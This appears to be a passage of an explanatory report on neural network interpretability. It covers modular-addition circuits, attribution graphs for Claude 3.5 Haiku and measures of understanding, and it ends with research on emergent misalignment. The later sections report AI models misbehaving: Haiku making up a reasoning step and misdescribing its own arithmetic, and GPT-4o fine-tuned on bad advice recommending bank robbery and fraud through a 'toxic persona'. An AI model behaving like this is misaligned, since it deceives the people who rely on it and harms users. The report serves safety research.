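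The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. In general, all the pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The catch is that opposite points average to the centre itself, which is on every line. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint there, although they add up to 8 and 10. In symbols, with p for the modulus, the Pizza's score at one frequency is

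|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The Clock has only the second factor. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle.

The two accounts therefore make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested by removing all but one circle from each network. As expected, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

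Both networks arrange numbers on circles, so a catalogue of features would have been much the same for each and missed the difference in method. A good fit can also mislead. With one circle isolated, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Pizza formula for about 99%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as decent confirmation of a wrong explanation.

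### How the neurons double an angle

Both accounts treated the block of neurons as a black box. The Pizza's midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, so the angle has to be doubled. Researchers had confirmed that the neurons do this, but only by running every possible pair of inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons double the angle.

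Each neuron has a preferred direction, and it is more active the closer the midpoint is to that direction. If θ is the midpoint's angle and φ belongs to the neuron, its activation is roughly max(0, cos(θ + φ)). The neuron then adds a wave to the scores of the candidate answers, and the wave is shifted by 2φ, twice the neuron's own angle. If γ is the angle for a candidate answer, adding up these contributions over every possible φ gives

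∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ),

with φ running from −π to π. The result is greatest when γ is 2θ, so the angle has doubled. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral the way students first learn to, by adding up thin rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. It doesn't take many. With θ and γ both at zero, sixteen evenly spaced neurons give 0.693, and the exact value is 0.667.

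Yip and colleagues found that the output shift was almost exactly twice the input angle across the neurons, and they confirmed the account in another 150 networks. They could also put a limit on the neurons' error without running every pair. They also explained why some supposed Pizza networks produced scores closer to the Clock's, which the earlier work had left unresolved. These networks also used doubled frequencies, which made up for the weakness with opposite points.

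*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem applies to problems such as finding the number below 15 that has remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 8 meets both. In the networks, each group of neurons that share a frequency narrows the answer to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals (about four apart in one Pizza network), and combining the groups leaves one candidate.

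The Clock and the Pizza therefore count as one algorithm or two depending on how much detail the description keeps. The general description covers more networks, but predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires the detailed one. Getting from the first account to an explanation of the neurons took nearly two years, even though the networks had only one layer and people have understood the mathematics of the task for centuries.

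### Tracing one answer through Claude

Anthropic's researchers trace how a model arrives at one word of one answer, since nobody expects to find a formula like this for a whole chatbot. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

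The first step is to build a replacement model, which substitutes more readable parts for Haiku's neurons. It uses a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block of neurons' output from its input, so it can take over the block's computation. Haiku's replacement model had 30 million features in total, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Each feature can contribute to all the later layers as well as its own.

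The replacement is far from exact. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. For Haiku, the researchers report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the smaller model's. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing part as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they copy the attention patterns from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but this is no evidence for the explanation, because the researchers added whatever was needed to make the outputs match.

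With these pieces held fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, so the researchers can calculate how much every earlier feature contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for capitals, 0.4 directly from features for Dallas and 0.4 from error nodes. The Texas features then supply half of its total input of 4.0. A diagram of all these contributions is called an attribution graph. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the weakest. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people then group and label the nodes by hand.

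The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them on Haiku itself. They choose their labels and groups before measuring the results so that they can't fit the labels to the outcome. One test used Amodei's example, the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the two-step account is true but incomplete.

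### Planning a rhyme

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku added a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, since it produces one word at a time.

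When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". The features also affected words in the middle of the line, such as "like", which helped set up the comparison with a rabbit. The last word changed only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

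Few of those lines would have ended with "rabbit" or "green" by chance, so 70% is a large effect. But the injection by itself shows only that these features can control the ending, since a strong enough injection might override whatever Haiku normally does. The suppression experiment is better evidence that Haiku was using them for this couplet. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan ahead, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

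A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, pointed out that faking a chain of thought is a similar kind of planning. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate step leading to it.

Haiku's account of its own arithmetic was wrong for a more benign reason. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, but developed its own method from having to get sums right. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

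The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic exercise. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, so the year had to be 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is an impressive test of a circuit claim because the researchers correctly predicted how changing a part they had identified in one setting would affect the output in a very different one.

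### What circuit tracing misses

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample. They say the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results show that Haiku can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

The method leaves out how the model directs its attention. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", one crucial step apparently worked by changing which words the attention heads attended to, so the graph could not show it.

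The replacement model may also work differently from the original. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves a blank for Copenhagen's country, a replacement with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The main replacement collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The resulting diagram is simpler but leaves out the chain, so it is wrong if Haiku does have one. Ameisen and colleagues measured such differences more generally by making the same change in the original and in the corrected replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

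Failing to find a suspicious mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a harmful mechanism lies behind an answer, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. A clean result lowers the chance only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that finding no problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Networks trained to be readable

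Another approach is to train networks whose computations are easier to separate. In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers described the sparse language models mentioned earlier, which they trained on Python code. After each update to the weights, the training program kept only the largest and set the rest to zero. Each neuron could then affect only a few others, which favored keeping unrelated computations apart.

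One circuit closes quotation marks in Python, where a piece of text must end with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. When researchers held everything outside the circuit at its average over ordinary training text, the circuit still worked. When they deleted the circuit's few connections, the network failed at the task.

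This is much simpler than the circuits found earlier in ordinary networks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit for producing "Mary" needed more than two dozen attention heads, and they did not try to explain the neurons. OpenAI's circuits do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, and a person can often understand one within a day.

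A network of this kind needs far more computing than an ordinary one to reach the same loss, and the researchers found it hard to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Developers are therefore unlikely to build a leading chatbot this way. Even in the small networks, a neuron picked at random is much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

It is also unclear how much these circuits reveal about ordinary models. Fixing the attention weights was enough to make training produce the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock, so forcing almost all the weights to zero may well change the learned method too. OpenAI's researchers have begun to address this with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse network and those of an ordinary one. If changing a readable feature in the sparse network has the expected effect on the ordinary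 one, the two probably share at least that part of the method.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, keep the original network and divide up its weights instead. They look for components that add up to the full set of weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The counting network has an obvious division, with the weights into and out of the second hidden neuron as one component and the rest as another. Removing the first component leaves three of the four answers unchanged, because it matters only when both inputs are on. Braun and colleagues could recover the mechanisms of toy networks in which they knew those mechanisms beforehand. This approach is appealing because the components are parts of the network itself, so there is no replacement that might compute in a different way.

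### Several explanations of the same network

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks, so both can be correct. It is more awkward that several explanations may fit one network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR so that they could search exhaustively for possible explanations. They found incompatible explanations of the same network that all passed the usual tests.

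This can happen when a network does the same job twice. Suppose we join the two XOR networks from the start of this report and let each contribute half of the output, with any positive output counting as "yes". A researcher could remove either the half that detects the two cases separately or the half that counts, and the remaining half would still get all four answers right. Two researchers could each isolate a circuit that is enough for the task and publish different accounts of how the network works. They would discover that their accounts were incomplete only by checking whether the network still works without their circuit.

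An explanation can also be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the circuit. In the counting network, the first hidden neuron has a value of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four pairs of inputs. We can say that it counts the inputs that are on, or that it detects whether at least one is on. On the second reading, the network answers yes when at least one input is on but not both. If a researcher swaps either neuron's value between any two of the four cases and records only whether the output is positive, both readings predict every result correctly. The exact outputs distinguish them. When both inputs are on and the second hidden neuron is held at zero, the output is 2, as the counting reading predicts, while the "at least one" reading predicts 1.

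Stricter measurements therefore rule out some explanations. But with large models, researchers often record only which word the model predicts next, or how probable that word is, and only on prompts they have chosen, so more explanations fit the results.

Several explanations of the same behaviour can be acceptable if they always make the same predictions. An engineer can calculate how a beam bends from forces or from energy, and the two methods give the same answer for every load. Explanations that match on everything researchers have tested but differ elsewhere are a problem. For example, a chatbot might refuse dangerous requests because a circuit detects the danger, or because the circuit detects the way people usually phrase such requests. Both explanations could pass every test on ordinary examples. To find out which is right, a researcher would have to try dangerous requests in unusual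 wording and harmless requests worded like typical dangerous ones, because the two explanations predict different responses only in those cases.

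## How much of a network has been understood

It is hard to say how much of a network anyone has understood when several explanations fit it. People have estimated the percentage for leading models at under 0.01%, about 3% and 90%. They counted different things, so all three figures could be roughly right about the same network.

### From 0.01% to 90%

The highest figure comes from Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata says he found similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3. The 90% figure doesn't measure how neurons work together. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

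The figure of 3% is older and vaguer. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Amodei in 2024 as guessing that people "maybe" understand 3% of how neural networks work. He could have meant the share of features that researchers had found, but that share depends on how finely they divide the features. For example, a small dictionary of features has a single feature for base64, while a larger one has three in its place, so explaining one feature covers the whole topic in the small dictionary but only a third of it in the larger one.

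Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave the lowest figure in an October 2026 response to Cammarata's essay. The figure is a rough judgement, but his research suggests why it is so low. In his August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) asked what it would mean to understand a leading model's internal computation completely. He began with models of dozens to hundreds of parameters (weights and biases), trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Even these can be "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". If researchers struggle to explain a few hundred parameters completely, they can have explained only a minute share of a model with hundreds of billions.

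The share of a network that has been understood depends on whether neurons or connections are counted. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, with a million connections between them. A researcher who knows the main function of 900 neurons in each layer has labelled 90% of the neurons. If she has also worked out what 100 of the connections contribute, she has explained 0.01% of the connections.

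Even labels for 90% of neurons are of limited use if a behaviour depends on many neurons at once. If a behaviour depends on ten neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of being labelled, the chance that all ten are labelled is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real labels are unlikely to be independent, since a researcher who understands nine neurons in a circuit can often guess the tenth.

### Connections that do nothing useful

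Counting connections is also difficult because some of them may have no function to explain. In the pentagon of five features, for example, the dog feature adds 0.31 to the reading for apples. Dogs and apples are unrelated, and the connection exists only because the two features share neurons.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection of this kind an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove such connections, because the features would still have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can then have a strong connection that looks as if it has a purpose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features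 were never active together.

Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a real but manageable model. They trained a one-layer transformer and rated its connections by how much each affects the output and whether it helps. They hope researchers will eventually be able to remove the interference and interpret the connections that remain. Until then, nobody knows how many connections need an explanation, and a count of all of them would include many accidental ones.

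### Testing a label by prediction

A plausible label can still be useless for predicting when a neuron will be active, so researchers test labels by how well they predict activity. The results depend heavily on the prediction task. Telling an activating passage from random text, as in Goodfire's 95% result, is easier than predicting how active a neuron will be on each word.

How researchers score the predictions also matters. Suppose a neuron's activations on three words are 10, 20 and 30, and someone using its label predicts 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect because the predictions rise in proportion to the real values, but every prediction is too low by a factor of ten. These predictions are good enough to show which words activate the neuron most, but not whether its activation will cross a threshold of 15.

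Neuron labels also tend to describe what activates a neuron. Even labels that predicted activations perfectly would not explain what the network does with those activations.

### Reconstructing the activations

With a sparse autoencoder or another readable substitute, researchers can ask how much of the original activity it reproduces. Barez and colleagues define the unexplained variance as

average of |h − ĥ|² / average of |h − h̄|²,

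where h is the network's activations on one input, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of h over all the inputs in the test. Always guessing the average gives 100% unexplained, and a perfect reconstruction gives 0%.

The fraction of variance explained counts all variation equally, although some of it may affect the network's output more than the rest. Suppose one neuron's activations have a variance of 99 and another's have a variance of 1. A substitute that reproduces the first exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance. But if the network's answer depends only on the second neuron, the substitute has lost all the information that determines the answer.

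### Loss recovered and computing effort

Researchers can avoid this by putting the reconstruction back into the network and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. The share of loss recovered is

(loss with the component removed − loss with the substitute) / (loss with the component removed − original loss).

Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0. Setting one component to zero raises the loss to 10, while replacing that component with a readable substitute raises it to 2.24. The substitute recovers 7.76 of the 8-point increase, or 97%.

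The same result looks very different when expressed as training compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, with no irreducible part, then a loss 1.12 times as high corresponds to 1.12⁻²⁰ of the compute, or about 10%. The network with the substitute is therefore about as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Both calculations depend on choices that have little to do with the explanation. A researcher might hold the component at its average instead of at zero, which usually does less damage. Some scaling laws also include an irreducible loss. The last row below uses an irreducible loss of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.154, both from the earlier comparison of scaling laws.

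| What the researcher calculates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, if removal raises the loss to 10 | 7.76 / 8 | 97% |
| Loss recovered, if removal raises it only to 5 | 2.76 / 3 | 92% |
| Equivalent computing, no irreducible loss | (2.24 / 2.0)⁻²⁰ | 10% |
| Equivalent computing, irreducible loss of 1.7 | (0.54 / 0.30)⁻⁶·⁵ | 2% |

Every row describes the same substitute. The figure for loss recovered is high mainly because it compares the substitute with a badly damaged network, so the figure for equivalent computing is usually less favorable. OpenAI reported its 2024 result for the GPT-4 autoencoder as equivalent computing, also about a tenth.

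Neither number measures understanding directly. An exact copy of the component would recover all the loss and match all the compute, but nobody would understand it better than the original. The measures support an explanation only if people can also understand the substitute.

Scores based on average loss also barely reflect rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a dangerous skill matters for one token in 10,000 and changes the average loss by 0.00045. A substitute that reproduced everything except that skill would still recover 99.99% of the loss.

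### Explanations that shorten a proof

A proof can test an explanation of a network without anyone counting neurons, features or connections. The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof, because one argument can cover many inputs. For example, the earlier proof that the counting network's output stays between 0 and 1 covered infinitely many pairs of inputs with only two cases.

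Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used explanations of how the networks do this to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

An idealised network for this task, with invented numbers, shows how an explanation can save work. The network receives four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. One attention head gives each number a share of its attention, and the network outputs whichever number has the largest total share. If each number gets more than three times as much attention as the number just below it, the largest number in the list outweighs even three copies of the next largest, and the network is always right. Checking this takes 63 comparisons between neighbouring numbers instead of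 running the network on all 16.8 million lists.

Now suppose one comparison fails, because 41 gets only 2.5 times as much attention as 40. The argument no longer covers lists in which 41 is the largest number. There are 285,935 of these, so the short proof guarantees an accuracy of only 98.3%. The network gets only four lists wrong, those with one 41 and three 40s. A proof that examined these cases separately would give a much better guarantee, but it would be longer.

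Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, with computer assistance, and compared the proofs' lengths and how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the real accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter guarantees. Proof length is therefore a more demanding measure than the share of labelled neurons, because a vague or mistaken label can't be used to shorten a proof by skipping cases.

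The main obstacle was small errors without any recognisable structure. Trained weights contain noise as well as a pattern, and anyone writing a proof has to assume the noise does the most harm it can. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 1.0. That can be enough to make the proof's guarantee useless, even if the terms nearly cancel in practice, and the worst case grows as errors pass from one layer to the next. Interference weights are a likely source of such terms in language models.

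Yip and colleagues extended the approach from attention to a block of neurons by explaining how the neurons in a modular addition network double an angle. The approach is still far from working on a chatbot, which is a much larger network and would need a precise definition of success. "Output the largest number" is easy to define mathematically, but nobody has a comparable definition of an honest answer.

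### Estimating behaviour from the weights

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed arguments less strict than proofs, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If the 100 leftover terms are each 0.01 in size and have random signs, their total will typically be about 0.1, compared with a worst case of 1. An estimate made this way can be wrong, but the leftover terms no longer overwhelm it.

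Hilton proposes a target that applies the idea to a whole network. Researchers normally estimate a model's loss by running it on a sample of inputs. Hilton wants to estimate the loss from the model itself, without running it on any inputs, and at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. He calls such an estimate deductive.

The counting network shows what this would look like, though for the average output instead of the loss. Let each input be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let s be their sum. The output is s when s is at most 1, and 2 − s after that. Sums near 1 are the most common, with a probability density that also rises as s and then falls as 2 − s. The average output is therefore

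∫₀¹ s × s ds + ∫₁² (2 − s) × (2 − s) ds = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

Knowing the shape of the function makes it possible to calculate this value exactly in a few lines. An estimate from running the network on random pairs would typically be off by about 0.024 with 100 pairs and about 0.0024 with 10,000.

Hilton reports that this target can be surprisingly hard to reach even with his tiny models. This helps explain his low figure for leading models, since it would be odd to claim to understand much of a chatbot when researchers have trouble with a network of a few hundred parameters. But a researcher could fail Hilton's test and still know something useful, such as which features made Haiku answer "Austin". Someone could also pass it with a long calculation that no person can follow, so passing wouldn't necessarily produce an explanation in the ordinary sense.

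The greatest benefit might be for failures too rare to find by sampling. A model that does something dangerous once in a billion inputs will probably not do it in a million tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate such probabilities in small transformers. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's output scores and extrapolated to the rare event. Another searched for inputs that produced the event, then corrected the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. Both did better than ordinary sampling, which is useful for safety, but searching for bad inputs still worked better than analysing the model's output scores.

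### What each measure says about the four tests

Researchers who use different methods report different measures, which makes it hard to compare their results or see whether the field is improving. Barez and colleagues propose judging all the results on five things: whether a method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the findings are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They add, "No single dimension suffices." The reason is easiest to see by comparing the measures with the four tests of understanding.

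For forecasts, the most relevant measure is what they call explanation utility:

chance of a correct prediction with the explanation − chance without it.

One way to test an explanation is to have people predict what a model will do on inputs they have not seen, and give the explanation to only some of them. If those with it are right 80% of the time and the others 76%, the explanation improved accuracy by four percentage points, however much of the loss the researchers recovered. This is a good test because it measures only what the explanation adds to what people could already predict. But studies with people are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may be no use to a doctor or a judge.

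To explain a behaviour after the event, a researcher needs to know which components caused it. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary to the extent that performance falls when it is removed, and sufficient to the extent that performance survives when everything else is removed. In the joined XOR network, the counting half and the other half each solve the whole task, so each has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 0%. A researcher who reported only the average, 50%, would leave out both facts. Barez and colleagues find that circuits in practice are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

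A researcher can also measure the share of prompts on which a circuit matters, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose that removing the circuit lowers a score by 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on five prompts. The circuit matters on 80% of them if the threshold is a fall of 0.05, but on only 40% if it is 0.35. Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds may have little theoretical basis. They also recommend repeating the analysis with reworded prompts and new random starting values, because a cause that disappears when the prompt is reworded is probably not the one the researcher was looking for.

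To measure how targeted an intervention is, Barez and colleagues define specificity as its effect on the chosen behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the chosen one. If switching off a feature reduces flattery by 40 points and changes three other behaviours by 2, 3 and 5 points, its specificity is 40/50, or 80%. If a researcher then tests a fifth behaviour and finds that it has changed by 30 points, the specificity drops to 50%, even though the intervention was just as damaging before the extra test. A more practical measure compares how often people fix a real error with and without the explanation.

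None of these measures provides a bound. When researchers measure a behaviour, they average over prompts they have chosen, and the average can be high even if the network fails disastrously on a prompt they left out. Compact proofs come closest because they cover every possible input, but they usually guarantee only that a certain share of answers is correct. With a guarantee of 98.3%, the network could still be wrong on any 1.7% of the lists. The fourth test requires acceptable behaviour on every input in the range, so for a task like this only a proof of 100% accuracy would fully meet it.

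| Test | Most relevant measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How much better people predict with the explanation | Whether it helps with very different inputs |
| Explanation | Necessity, sufficiency and stability | Whether a different mechanism would score as well |
| Targeted change | Specificity, and errors that people manage to fix | Side effects on behaviours nobody tested |
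| Bound | A proof that covers the whole range of inputs | Whether anyone can write one for a large network |

A single percentage would have to combine these measures, and no weighting could suit everyone. A company that wants to repair a chatbot's flattery might accept a poor bound if it can make a specific change, while a regulator deciding whether the chatbot can control a power station might prefer a good bound to a specific change. The figures of 0.01%, 3% and 90% aren't enough to decide either case. The company would learn more from a trial in which engineers repair real faults, half with the explanation and half without.

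## Whether knowledge of the inside predicts or repairs behaviour

A trial that let only half the engineers look inside a faulty model would settle much of this question. The closest trial so far used AI agents as the engineers and planted habits as the faults. Most of the other evidence is less direct. Researchers find something inside a model that seems to control a behaviour, and must then work out whether they learned anything that ordinary testing would have missed. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to widespread bad behaviour, is a good first case because researchers have studied it both by looking inside models and by testing their behaviour.

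### A model that turned hostile

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's group found this by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then found the same effect with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, and all of them became broadly misaligned. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice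 had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. Copies without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, they suspected that the training drew on something the model already had.

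Developers failed to predict this result even though they knew exactly what was in the training data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several cases in which the way models generalise surprised researchers.

### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They ran the original model and the badly trained copies on the same 44 questions, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the copies. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the feature's direction to the activations to see whether the answers turned malicious. Ten of these features had the strongest effects.

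The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the toxic persona. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, while subtracting it from the badly trained copies improved their behaviour. Several of the other nine features represented forms of sarcasm, such as long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

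Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character than from a helpful assistant. Training the model further on bad advice therefore strengthens the nasty character, and the model starts to show that character's other habits too.

A small calculation shows how quickly a toxic character could come to dominate a model. Suppose the model gives a helpful character 99% of the weight and a toxic one 1%, and that the helpful character writes insecure code 5% of the time and the toxic one 80%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds on the toxic character by 80/5, or 16. Its weight rises to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three. These numbers are invented, and real training changes these weights much more gradually, but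 a modest preference for one character can add up in the same way over 6,000 examples.

This does well on the second test, explanation after the event, because the behaviour gets stronger and weaker with the proposed cause, and black-box testing could not have identified that cause. Some chains of thought from OpenAI's reasoning models hinted at it by mentioning a "bad boy persona", but only an intervention shows that something inside the model affects the behaviour.

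### Where the persona explanation runs out

An explanation should also help with new cases. The persona explanation predicts that training on any data that a nasty character is much more likely to produce will cause broad misalignment, and that training on good data will reverse it. Both predictions have some support. After the OpenAI team trained the insecure-code model on secure code for just 35 steps, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

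Li and colleagues found results that fit the persona explanation less well. They kept the content of several training sets but changed the format, for instance by turning medical questions into requests to complete a Python function. On average, changing the format cut misalignment by about half. The persona explanation gives no reason to expect so large a drop, since bad medical advice is presumably just as typical of a nasty character when it is written as code.

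They also checked whether a badly trained model is bad everywhere, as one might expect of a villain. Before training, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts that people could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The distance between a prompt with activations x and the average training prompt, with activations m, was

distance = 1 − (x · m) / (|x| |m|),

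which is zero when the two point in the same direction. After training, prompts close to the training data drew the most harmful answers. Over twelve combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. The models before training showed almost no such pattern, at −0.07. Nor, on average, did models that had merely received an instruction to be evil. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona.

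That seems too strong. A model could have acquired a nasty character and still show it more readily on prompts that resemble its training. Wang and colleagues also studied GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues studied smaller open models. But anyone who defends the persona explanation this way has to say when the character will appear, and the distance measure predicts that better than the persona does.

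There are also doubts about how stable the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on good answers, largely because those answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign a model, realign it and misalign it again. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. It is unclear whether the quick recoveries at OpenAI had the same cause.

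Part of the difficulty is that "misalignment" covers several behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight of them separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ a good deal in what they do. Earlier, Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. They write that their understanding of how these features lead to behaviour is limited, and that improving it may require work on circuits.

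### Forecasts with and without a look inside

The best evidence that internal features can give an early warning comes from the OpenAI team, which trained copies of GPT-4o on good answers mixed with varying shares of bad ones. The models showed misalignment on the team's behavioural test only when at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

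In this case, looking inside the model worked better than the behavioural test. But a developer who read the training data would probably also have noticed that one answer in twenty was malicious, at least if the errors were obvious. The feature's rise at 5% malicious data is also hard to act on, because it occurred in models that behaved well on every question. An alarm set at that level would have flagged models that might never have caused trouble.

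Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well reading the training data can predict a model's failures. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy. The task was to predict, before training, which failures would become significantly more common. Leading language models did little better than chance when simply asked. A better system used an AI to read the data and rate how coherently and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common each failure usually was and how often the model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning. Given one case in which a failure became significantly more common and one in which it didn't, the system rated the first as more likely about 80% of the time.

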